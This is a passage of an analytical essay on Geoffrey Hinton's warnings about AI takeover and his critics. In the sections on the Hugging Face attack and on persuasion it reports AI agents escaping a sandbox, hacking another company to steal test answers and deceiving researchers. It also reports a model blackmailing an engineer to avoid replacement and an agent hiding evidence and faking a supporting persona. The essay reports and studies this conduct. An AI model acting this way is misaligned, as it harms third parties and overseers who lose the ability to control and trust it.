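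In 2025 Hinton ranked his reasons, which he had not done in 2023, when he called them "complicated". A recollection from two years later deserves some caution, but this one fits the earlier evidence well. He had listed age first when he gave Lazarus his reasons, and he left Google within a week of the conference. The tweet mentions only free speech, but he wrote it to correct a particular error, so it is weak evidence that nothing else mattered.

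The most likely account is that Hinton was ready to retire anyway, and that his wish to speak about AI safety determined when he left and what he did next. These motives are compatible, but the second is more newsworthy. In the podcast's trailer, transcribed in Metacast's *Godfather of AI*, Bartlett asks why he left and Hinton seems to reply, "so that I could talk freely at a conference", because the producers cut the sentence about retirement.

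### How employment limited him

"As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," Hinton told MIT Technology Review, meaning that he could not discuss AI safety without worrying about Google's business. In other interviews he described a rule he imposed on himself, though the remark alone could suggest that the company had forbidden him to speak. He told Lazarus that self-censorship is inevitable in any organisation, even one that does not tell people what to say. He told PBS that it would not be "honest to take the money from the company" and then completely ignore its interests.

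Hinton did not mention a contract that silenced him or an order to keep quiet in any of these interviews. When Bartlett asked whether he could have talked about safety while at Google, Hinton said that he could. He said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and had told him he could do whatever he liked on the subject. He thought he might have got away with saying things that damaged the company, but said "it just feels wrong to me". He probably had the usual duty to protect Google's trade secrets, but that duty normally continues after an employee leaves, so resigning would not have released him.

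Hinton had been less restricted at Google than the phrase "free to speak" suggests. He had already discussed human extinction on CBS before he left. When PBS asked what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months earlier, he replied, "Not much, really." But he had avoided public criticism of Google and its competitors, and The Daily Dot treated his refusal to endorse open letters calling for a moratorium as part of the same reticence. Leaving mostly let him answer questions without thinking about Google first. He also gave many more interviews, at least partly because of the publicity about his resignation.

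Some of Google's other researchers had criticised the company without resigning first. Timnit Gebru lost her job there in 2020 after a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper, which she co-wrote. Meredith Whittaker had organised employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones, and left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, but Google says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said he had not supported Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others when they took real risks early in their careers.

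When CNN asked Hinton about Gebru's criticism, he replied that her concerns were different from his and not "as existentially serious", and that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving. "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong," Whittaker said. She thought employees had more power inside a company, where they can collectively refuse to do the work. Project Maven is some evidence for her view, since Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract after employees protested. But what happened to her and Gebru supports Hinton's point that speaking out is harder from inside.

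Her complaint about solidarity is harder to answer. Hinton could have believed that superintelligence was the greater danger and still defended colleagues who had raised smaller ones, and he did not explain in his reply to CNN why he hadn't. He did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment.

### What he said about Google and its competitors

Hinton praised Google as soon as he left. He told several interviewers that he had good things to say about the company and that people would find them more credible once he no longer worked there.

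His main example was Google's restraint with chatbots. He told Lazarus that Google had them "quite a long time ago" and behaved responsibly by not releasing them. He blamed Microsoft for ending this restraint. Microsoft had funded the computing behind ChatGPT, and once OpenAI gave it the technology, Google "had to put these things out there". He said a company can hold back only while it leads. At EmTech he described the race as inevitable under capitalism and said Google had done nothing wrong in developing its AI.

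By 2025 he was giving a less flattering explanation of why Google had held back its chatbots. He told Bartlett it was "possibly because they were worried about their reputation", whereas OpenAI had no reputation to lose and could take the risk. Bartlett suggested that Google also had its search business to protect, and Hinton agreed that this had since become a concern. Such caution may still benefit the public, but it lasts only as long as it suits the company. Popular Science noted that Bloomberg had interviewed Google employees in the weeks before he left, many of whom believed there had been "ethical lapses" throughout the company's AI work.

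Hinton's praise for Google has some credibility because he had worked there for a decade and no longer depended on it for a salary. But he was defending only its decision not to release its chatbots early, while many of its critics were complaining about how it treated its staff and the harm its existing products did.

Hinton was more critical of OpenAI in the Bartlett interview. He said he was fairly sure, though he did not know the precise details, that the company had indicated it would use a significant fraction of its computing power for safety research and had then reduced that fraction. He thought this was one reason his former student Ilya Sutskever had left.

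### What he gave up and what he kept

Hinton has said openly that he joined Google for money. He has a son with learning difficulties, and he wanted to be sure that his son "would never be out on the street". He thought that would take several million dollars, which he could not earn as a professor. He taught an online course hoping to make a lot of money, but it made none. So when he was 65, he and his two students put DNNresearch up for auction among the big technology firms.

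Ten years later he no longer needed the income. When Bartlett asked what he would tell his children about losing jobs to AI, Hinton answered that he had worked for Google for 10 years and "they have enough money". In 2023 he gave up a part-time salary, a senior title and a job in which Google had let him do "pretty much" what he liked. He kept his savings, his reputation and his position as professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. Whittaker portrayed him as rich and invested in many AI start-ups, which would mean he kept a financial stake in the industry as well.

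Hinton was 75 and wanted to retire, so he sacrificed little by resigning, and much less than Gebru did. His resignation is therefore weaker evidence of how strongly he held his beliefs than it would be if he had lost his livelihood, though this doesn't affect whether his warnings are correct.

He also turned down Google's offer to let him work on safety, which may have been the largest loss. A week after the announcement, he told PBS that learning to control superintelligence would take "lots of little experiments" by the people building it, mainly researchers in companies. By his own account, he was leaving the kind of place where the most useful work would happen. His declining skill as a programmer explains part of the decision, but a senior scientist can direct other people's experiments, and Hinton had spent decades supervising students who did much of the work.

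### His partial regret

Metz reported that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work. Several outlets dropped the qualification; the BBC, for example, reported that he "now regretted his work". Hinton told Lazarus on the same day, "I don't really have regrets." In October 2023, the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* reported that he had told *60 Minutes* he had no regrets because of the technology's enormous potential. In 2026 he again expressed some regret.

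These statements are easier to reconcile if he regrets how things may turn out but not his choice to work on AI. He told Lazarus that the decision "may have turned out to be unfortunate" but had been wise at the time.

Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." By calling it an excuse, he half admitted that it is a poor one. The moral objection is that this reasoning would excuse almost anything. A burglar is still guilty even if another burglar would have robbed the same house, and if every researcher in a field can use the same excuse, nobody is responsible for what the field produces.

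In a well-known example from 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work and can take a job developing chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought George could still rightly refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Hinton's case is easier to defend, since Hinton did not think of neural networks as weapons and expected great benefits from them.

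The excuse also depends on the claim that other people would have built powerful neural networks without him. They very probably would have, given that several researchers found backpropagation independently. But few people persisted with the approach as Hinton did, so his absence might have delayed the technology by some years. He now says the world urgently needs time to work out how to develop AI safely, so he can hardly treat such a delay as worthless.

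Hinton told Lazarus that "until very recently" the benefits looked great and certain, while the risks looked distant and uncertain. This is a better defence than saying that someone else would have done the work. People should judge a decision by what someone could reasonably have known at the time, and in 1986 or 2012 few researchers expected human-level AI soon. The defence is a fair answer on AI takeover, meaning a lasting loss of human control to AI systems.

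The excuse is less convincing for deliberate misuse, the danger Hinton was discussing when he offered it to the Times. He told the newspaper that he found it hard to see how to stop malicious people from misusing AI. He had already predicted political misuse in his 2015 conversation with Nick Bostrom, and he stayed at Google for almost eight more years.

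## His argument that AI could take control from people

Hinton distinguishes the danger that people will use AI to do harm from the danger that AI systems will take control from people, whether or not anybody intended harm. In a June 2025 interview with Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that misuse accounts for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones.

### Harms that need no takeover

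His list of nearer dangers has changed little since 2023:

- **False media.** He told The New York Times that fake pictures, videos and text could leave ordinary people unable to tell what is true. People who want power could also use AI to divide a society, as Fortune reported in May 2023.
- **Job losses.** He expects AI to replace a great deal of routine office work. GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton* lists widening inequality and social unrest alongside the lost jobs. Hinton blames the economic system for this more than the technology.
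- **Cyberattacks.** AI makes it cheaper to write convincing fraudulent messages and to find flaws in software. He told Bartlett that he had split his savings among three banks in case an attack brought one down.
- **Engineered pathogens.** A small group with a grudge and modest skills might use AI to design a dangerous virus.
- **Autonomous weapons.** Weapons that choose their own targets would make it easier for powerful countries to invade weak ones, because fewer of their own soldiers would die.

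None of these requires superintelligence, so all of them would still matter if the takeover argument failed.

### The argument in five steps

Hinton's talks and interviews contain an argument with five premises:

1. AI will become smarter than people.
2. Companies are building AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps. An agent with a goal will form subgoals, meaning aims that it adopts because they help with the goal.
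3. Gaining control and staying in operation are useful subgoals for almost any goal.
4. A system smarter than people could persuade or outwit anyone who tried to stop it.
5. There are few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, so people should not count on being able to do it.

Hinton argues that AI agents may permanently take control from people. His first premise is that AI may become more intelligent than people, which he supports mainly by arguing that digital networks can pool what they learn. His second is that agents pursuing a goal will adopt subgoals, including gaining control, just as someone who wants to get to Europe must first get to an airport.

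The third premise is older than Hinton's concern about it. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves n other outcomes open. If each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the one that its goal ranks highest, the probability that its best outcome requires staying on is

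P = n / (n + 1)

If one choice leads to a single outcome and another keeps 99 others open, the second is better for 99% of goals picked at random. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But the calculation assumes a random goal and an agent that plans perfectly. Developers don't pick goals at random, and training produces imperfect planners. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that control is useful for most goals, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular trained system will try to get it.

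The five premises also don't show that AI would take control just because control would be useful to it. Money helps with almost any human goal, yet most people never rob a bank, because they care about other things and are afraid of prison. Hinton therefore needs a claim about what else the system cares about. He supplied one in Toronto in November 2026, at the lecture series named after him. Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, quotes him as saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things".

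### Whether AI will become smart enough

LeCun rejects the argument and told a meeting in Seoul in October 2026 that an AI takeover is science fiction, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software development, mostly repeats knowledge people have already accumulated. He also expects progress to come gradually and in many fields, which he thinks rules out the sudden appearance of a superhuman AI that dominates everyone.

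His two exceptions are large. Software is the field in which an AI system would break into computers or help build its successor. The rest of his claim is also becoming harder to defend. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude model had helped discover an enzyme system with properties similar to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. His claim is also about today's AI, so it does not contradict Hinton's premise, which concerns later systems.

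LeCun's point about gradual progress is better. It suggests that people would see failures in weaker systems first and have time to fix them, though it doesn't show that AI will stay below human level. Hinton thinks there will be little time. Kennedy reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026) that Hinton believes AI will soon be able to develop its own next version without human help. Hinton said in Tenerife in October that AI could plausibly outdo people at almost all intellectual tasks within a decade, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

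Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, criticizes Hinton's argument more harshly. In an interview with the French newspaper Libération, published in English as Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he says Hinton believes that "we have figured out how the brain works" and can reproduce it in silicon, copy it at will and combine what the copies learn until superintelligence results. Jordan says that "none of the steps in this argument is credible."

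Jordan misstates the first step of Hinton's argument. Hinton told an interviewer in 2025, in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, that he had dreamed of winning a Nobel Prize for figuring out how the brain works. He added, "But I didn't figure out how the brain works." His case for digital intelligence depends on how it differs from the brain. Companies already use the copying step, routinely training networks by pooling changes from many copies. Jordan's doubt that the process must end in superintelligence is better founded, because that outcome does not follow from copying alone.

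### The carbon dioxide example

Hinton gave his clearest illustration of a harmful subgoal in a September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, which Ma (2026) summarises in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In his example, someone tells an AI agent to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and a moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best way is to get rid of people.

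Hinton then questioned his own example. He said a "really smart" AI would realise that people had asked for less carbon dioxide because they wanted a better world to live in, so "getting rid of people isn't probably what they intended".

Critics have made the same point for years. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker mocked the idea of a machine clever enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand an instruction. Hinton's concession is a problem for the simplest version of his argument, because an agent that misreads its instructions so badly is probably not smart enough to outwit everyone who tries to stop it. A less capable agent could still do terrible damage if people had connected it to power stations or weapons, but then the argument would hardly depend on its fourth premise.

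The danger from a very intelligent system must therefore come from its motives. A con artist understands what an elderly victim wants and uses that understanding to steal. Similarly, an AI system could work out what people meant by an instruction but use that knowledge mainly to predict who will object. Hinton said in the Atlantic interview that more intelligent AIs might make people safer if their main concern was human well-being, but that at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them".

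In that sentence, "the goal you give them" could mean what the developer intended or what the training rewarded. The first would be no problem, but Hinton fears the second. Developers now shape chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. He said in Toronto that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

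He also argued that a benevolent superintelligence might take over. It would push people aside only when its task required that, but if it were much smarter than people, "a lot of the time it just will take control away from us", because this would be the way to get things done. Three invented plans for reducing carbon dioxide show the difference between this and the first version of the example:

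| Plan | Speed | People survive | People stay in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade countries to stop burning fossil fuels | Slow | Yes | Yes |
| Seize the world's energy systems | Fast | Yes | No |
| Get rid of people | Fast | No | No |

An agent that cares only about carbon dioxide has no reason to avoid the third plan. One that also cares about human welfare will reject that plan but may well choose the second, an AI takeover without extinction, because it would spare people decades of heat and floods. But a really smart AI would understand that people want to run their own affairs, just as it would understand that they want to live. If it acted on everything they meant, it would choose the first plan. So the concession applies to losing control as well as to extinction, and Hinton's argument has to rest on the claim that developers do not know how to make a system care about the right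 things in the right proportions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test on an unreleased model with its guardrails switched off. The model was supposed to solve the test in a sandbox, a closed environment without free access to the outside world, but it got out and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

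The early accounts understated the scale of the attack. Hugging Face's analysis described two agents that had been active on the internet for more than four days and then carried out over 17,600 hacking actions. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) dates the hacking to 9–13 July. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had compromised.

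Hinton cites the attack as evidence for his argument. He stressed in the Atlantic interview that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive the researchers about what they were doing. In October he told The Guardian that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to one another as science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

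LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents and says the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed" and calls the incidents "totally preventable". Jordan also blames bad engineering. He told Cerf that no chemical engineer would allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong, and he thinks OpenAI's experiments encouraged the behaviour.

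They are right about the engineering. OpenAI had removed the guardrails and told the agents to find ways of exploiting a software flaw, so the hacking itself was no surprise. But OpenAI did not ask them to attack another company or to hide what they had done. Breaking out and stealing the answers were subgoals of the kind Hinton's second premise requires. The deception is also relevant to the carbon dioxide example. An agent that conceals an action has, in some working sense, represented that people would object to it. If these agents could predict the objection, they acted anyway.

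LeCun's claim that better design could have prevented the attack is plausible but offers limited reassurance. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards in response to the July attack. AI systems are getting better at finding flaws, so a sandbox is weak protection if it has to be flawless to work.

The incident is poor evidence for the rest of the argument. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the public record of the attack shows no sign that they sought lasting control or fought to keep running. They were not generally smarter than people, and people discovered the attack and cleaned up after it. OpenAI had also set up the conditions to bring out hacking, so it is hard to say how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

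Hinton relies on other evidence for the subgoal of staying in operation. At a session in July 2025, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he answered LeCun's optimism by pointing out that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. In the best-known case, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 invented company emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose him. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. The result shows that a model can produce a harmful plan for its own survival when a situation invites one. It gives little evidence of how often such situations arise, or of whether the model was pursuing survival or completing a story that seemed to call for blackmail.

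### Designed-in objectives

LeCun also made a more basic objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), where he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals competing for status, and a machine would lack it unless someone built it in.

Hinton's third premise gets around this. An AI system doesn't need to enjoy power in order to pursue it, any more than a traveller needs to enjoy airports. What LeCun needs is a reason to think that engineers can keep useful but unwelcome subgoals in check, and he has offered one in his plans for what he calls objective-driven AI. Before acting, such a system would predict the results of many possible plans and choose the plan a with the lowest total cost:

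cost(a) = T(a) + Σ λⱼ Gⱼ(a)

T(a) measures how far the predicted result falls short of the task, each Gⱼ is a penalty for breaking one guardrail, and λⱼ is that penalty's weight. In the carbon dioxide example, a large enough penalty for harming people would rule out eliminating them, however well that accomplished the task. The guardrails would be part of the system's design, so a user's prompts could not override them.

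The proposal addresses Hinton's argument only if engineers can specify the penalties. They cannot write a rule for recognising harm any more than they could write one for recognising a cat, so a network would have to learn at least part of each penalty from examples, and it might learn the wrong thing. A planner that searches millions of plans for the best-scoring one is also likely to find the odd ones that score well only because the penalty is wrong. Loss of control may be even harder to define than injury, since every useful assistant makes some decisions for people.

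LeCun's design is a proposal for future systems, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company that builds on language models. LeCun says developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, and this works for many of them. But Hinton and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop learning from human feedback, regard that method as a temporary fix. Hinton and LeCun disagree more about how hard it will be to give a powerful AI safe motives than about whether it needs them.

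### Whether people could stop it

Hinton argues that a superintelligence trying to take control would talk people out of switching it off. He has often pointed out that Donald Trump did not go to the US Capitol himself when his supporters invaded it. An AI system that could only produce words might get people to act for it in the same way. In August 2025 he compared such a system's power over people to that of an adult bribing a three-year-old with sweets.

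Christiano described a smaller example at the Toronto lectures. In a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier in 2026, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid evidence of its actions and created a second persona, posing as an ordinary user, to vouch for its request. It also hacked the maintainer's email. Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

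This case shows that an agent can treat a human overseer as an obstacle and try social pressure on them. It does not show superhuman persuasion, since people have long invented false supporters. The fourth premise, that a smart enough system would defeat everyone's efforts to stop it, is a much stronger claim. Intelligence helps in a contest, but so do money, police, physical access and moving first. Hinton's argument is most convincing if companies and governments have already handed much of their work to AI systems, because switching them off would then be disruptive even if the systems deceived no one.

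His fifth premise is an observation about the world. Field reports that he repeated it in Toronto, citing nature as evidence. He compared human supervision of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and added that the difference in intelligence could be much greater.

There are more counterexamples in human society than in nature. Patients hire surgeons who know far more than they do, and elected politicians with no scientific training have directed physicists and generals. These arrangements work partly because the experts are people too, who want to keep their salaries and reputations and stay out of prison, and partly because other experts can check them. A superintelligence might have none of these reasons to behave. The premise is therefore a good reason not to assume that people will stay in charge, but it cannot prove that they will lose control,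 because every case on either side involves evolved creatures whose motives nobody designed.

### Maternal instincts

Hinton usually allows one exception to the fifth premise, which is that a baby can control its mother. For years he used the example to show how unusual such control is. He based a proposal on it at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025.

According to zhangxinyue (2025), he told the conference that keeping AI "submissive", the strategy many people in the industry favoured, would not work because a system much smarter than its owners would find ways around their restrictions. He said developers should instead give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about people after surpassing them. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, presents this as Hinton's remedy for AI's tendency to seek more control.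 The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes a relationship in which people would stop thinking of themselves as the boss and would relate to AI as a child does to its mother.

The proposal follows from the carbon dioxide concession. If a superintelligence will understand people perfectly well and nobody can restrain it by force, people can only try to shape its motives. But a baby has less control over its mother than the word "control" suggests. It can get fed by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. A good mother also often overrules her child for its own benefit, and she expects it to grow up and take charge of its own life. Under Hinton's proposal, people might be safe and well looked after but never take charge of theirs.

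At the same conference, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom the press calls the "godmother of AI", rejected the maternal model and argued for human-centred AI, according to Eastgate Software's company blog. CNN reports that she thought Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way, and that she wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Li's objection makes a persuasive case for what people should want, but it does not answer Hinton's claim that they may be unable to get it. Her aim is plainly the better one if people can keep control of superintelligence, because they would then have no need of a machine mother, but insisting on human agency will not protect them if they cannot. Buntz (2026) reported in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Hinton and Li still disagreed on some questions a year later, when they shared the main stage at the same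 conference with Andrew Ng, the co-founder of the education company Coursera.

LeCun was more receptive to Hinton's proposal than to his warnings. In August 2025 he described it as a simplified version of his own plan for hardwired objectives, and named empathy and submission to humans as two guardrails AI would need. Hinton had just told his audience that submission would fail, so he and LeCun agree only on empathy.

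### What it would take to build one

Hinton admitted in Las Vegas that he did not know how to do this technically. A human mother's care depends on hormones and a long evolutionary history, and an AI system has neither. Developers would have to produce the disposition through training and would face at least four problems.

Developers would first need something to train on. If people rate a model's answers for kindness, training will favour answers that sound kind, and a system could learn to produce them without giving people's welfare any weight when it acts. Concern for people's welfare would also have to persist in situations unlike those in training, including ones in which the system has far more power. Developers would then need a way to check for it, and observing good behaviour is not enough if a model can recognise when it is being tested.

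The last problem, which Hinton raised in Tenerife, is whether a protective disposition could survive in a system able to rewrite its own code. His third premise gives him some grounds for hope. An agent that cares about people will predict that removing this concern would lead to outcomes it now ranks as bad, so it has a reason to keep it, just as a loving mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child. Hinton made roughly this point in Las Vegas, where he said that most caring AI systems would not want to lose the instinct. But a system that had mistakenly learned to care about people's comfort and not their freedom would protect that preference for the same reason, and would resist anyone who tried to correct it.

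### From tiger cub to alien beings

In 2025 Hinton often compared AI to a cute tiger cub. He said anyone raising one should worry unless they were almost certain that the adult animal would have no wish to kill them. The sensible course with a tiger cub is to get rid of it, because its nature is fixed, but Hinton thinks nobody will stop the development of AI. On the podcast One Decision, he said that "the only hope" is to work out how to make a benevolent superintelligence.

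By 2026 he was speaking more often of "alien beings", already the title of the July 2025 session. He used the phrase for a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May, which MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) describes as partly about how people might coexist with superintelligent AI. In October he told The Guardian that people had only "a couple of years to adapt" to the beings they were creating. A week later he gave a talk in Tenerife called "Making Alien Beings". He told The Telegraph there that "we should make them so they really care about us" and that "if we don't do that, we're toast". ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a Spanish news agency's report from Tenerife, contrasted his image of AI as a mother caring for a helpless baby with that of an obedient assistant.

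Companies are forming the motives of AI systems now, largely from human writing. The word "alien" is useful for minds whose motives may be unlike human ones, but it obscures this process, because aliens would arrive with their motives already formed. Hinton himself relies on this difference. Lichtenberg reports that at his New York talk in May 2026, Hinton compared choosing training data to bringing up a child, and asked whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

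In the same talk he explained why he expects companies to get this wrong. Millions of years of competition between groups made humans loyal to their own group and cruel to others, and he thinks a race between companies to build the smartest AI will also produce beings that "aren't nice" towards people. He said someone who cared about humanity's future would place "lots and lots of bets" on different ways of making better beings, while someone who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would put the money into one huge computer.

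## His probability estimates and his record as a forecaster

Hinton usually puts the risk from AI at 10% to 20%, although his argument for why AI might take control from people does not produce a probability. People in the AI industry call such a figure P(doom), an informal name for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. News reports often repeat Hinton's figure without specifying which event or period he had in mind.

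### What he has said

In March 2023 he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, but he gave no number. In May 2024 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that there was a 50% chance that in between five and 20 years people would have to confront an AI trying to take over. This estimate included attempts that might fail. Soon afterwards, in a talk with the evaluation group METR, he said he personally put the existential threat above 50%. He did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and after taking their opinions into account he considered 10% to 20% plausible.

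Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% attracted wide attention in December 2024, when Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister, asked him on BBC Radio 4 whether he had revised an earlier estimate of one in ten. Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the "godfather" of AI*, a Greek news report, describes the figure in one place as the chance of extinction within three decades and in another as the chance of "catastrophic consequences". His quoted answer does not specify an event or a period.

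In April 2025 he gave CBS the same range for the chance that AI systems "will take over", and called it a "wild guess". *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he was more confident that the probability was between 1% and 99%, and thought nearly all experts would agree. LeCun presumably would not, since he calls an AI takeover science fiction. Two months later the Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported that Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 20% on *The Diary of a CEO*. He had actually said 10% to 20%, and had called it a gut feeling based partly on the hope that enough research would produce AI that never wants to harm people.

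Hinton gave his most alarming public answer on 9 September 2026, when *Newsnight* asked him about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger had written that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was greater than 10%. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," Hinton replied, adding that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quotes those words but wrongly reports that he endorsed a probability of "over 10%".

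| Date | Event | Period | Figure | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI wipes out humanity | None given | "Not inconceivable" | No number |
| May 2024 | People must confront an AI trying to take over | 5 to 20 years | 50% | Covers failed attempts too |
| Mid-2024 | Existential threat | None given | Over 50% | Before allowing for other people's opinions |
| December 2024 | Extinction, in press reports | 30 years, in press reports | 10% to 20% | His quoted answer was only the range |
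| April 2025 | AI takes control | None given | 10% to 20% | "Wild guess"; very likely between 1% and 99% |
| June 2025 | AI wipes people out | None given | 10% to 20% | Gut feeling; hopes for enough safety research |
| June 2026 | Extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% | Lichtenberg's summary of his view |
| September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% | "Not unreasonable"; asked about Hubinger's figure |
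| October 2026 | AI "will destroy us" | None in the headline | 1% | Headline of an El País interview |

### Why the figures are not comparable

Most of these figures answer different questions. Suppose that extinction requires three things to happen in turn: superintelligence arrives within the period (S), it leads to an AI takeover (T), and the takeover leads to human extinction (E). Then

P(extinction) = P(S) × P(T | S) × P(E | T)

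where P(T | S) means the probability of a takeover if superintelligence arrives. The numbers below are invented. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Case | P(S) | P(T given S) | P(E given T) | Takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 80% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Shorter period | 40% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Control is harder | 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
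| Takeover usually spares people | 80% | 25% | 5% | 20% | 1% |

Someone who believed the starting values could truthfully answer 10% for extinction, 20% for takeover, 25% for takeover given superintelligence, or 50% for extinction given takeover. An interviewer who heard all four answers might think that person was inconsistent. The calculation also leaves out extinction without a takeover, for instance from a virus that people had designed with AI. Including it would raise the total probability of extinction.

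The period matters just as much. Hinton's 10% of September 2026 looks like the bottom of his usual range, but it was for ten years, and press reports attach the usual range to 30. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction within three decades would be

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A risk of 10% to 20% over 30 years would come to about 3.5% to 7% a decade if it were spread evenly, which would make the September answer the more pessimistic one. But the risk is probably not spread evenly, since Hinton expects superintelligence fairly soon and the danger might be concentrated in the years around its arrival. In that case the two figures could be close.

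### The 1% headline

On 21 October 2026 El País published an interview with Hinton under the headline "I'm not a doomer. I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". Taken literally, that is a tenth to a twentieth of his usual estimate. It also conflicts with his *Newsnight* interview six weeks earlier, in which he said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

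The last row of the worked example shows that a 20% chance of takeover is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction, but this does not reconcile his estimates, because on *Newsnight* he had found 10% reasonable for AI killing all humans. He is also unlikely to have changed his mind. The Guardian had published his defence of taking a 10% risk seriously eight days before the El País interview appeared, and he gave The Telegraph his "toast" warning at the same festival in Tenerife.

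Alpañés, who conducted the interview, describes Hinton as devoting his time to warning about the dangers of AI, which doesn't suggest that he had stopped worrying. He seems to say "I'm not a doomer" to separate himself from people who consider disaster almost certain, and he may have chosen a small round number for contrast. This is a guess, and his meaning is unclear, so the 1% figure is weak evidence that he has lowered his estimate.

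### Allowing for other people's opinions

The gap between "over 50%" and "10% to 20%" has a clearer explanation. If Hinton privately thought the risk was 50% and four equally qualified colleagues each thought it was 5%, the average would be

(50 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 14%

which is within the range he gives in public. Philosophers have long debated how far people should move towards the opinions of equally informed peers, and moving some way is a reasonable response to a question on which experts disagree so widely. Hinton has criticised LeCun for failing to do it, saying that anyone who considers the risk minuscule must be giving almost no weight to the many other experts who think otherwise.

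Hinton's practice of adjusting his estimate to account for colleagues' opinions can mislead an audience that doesn't know about it. A minister who hears 14% from Hinton and 5% from one of those colleagues, and averages the two, counts the colleague's opinion twice. Hinton would be clearer if he regularly gave two estimates, one based on his own reasons and one that also accounts for other people's views.

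### Huang's attack and the bus

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models. In September 2026 he singled out Hinton on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," he said, and he called the 10% to 20% figure "not grounded on science", as Constantin reports. Huang has a financial interest in rapid AI development, though he also told Klein that laboratories should not release AI they do not have under control.

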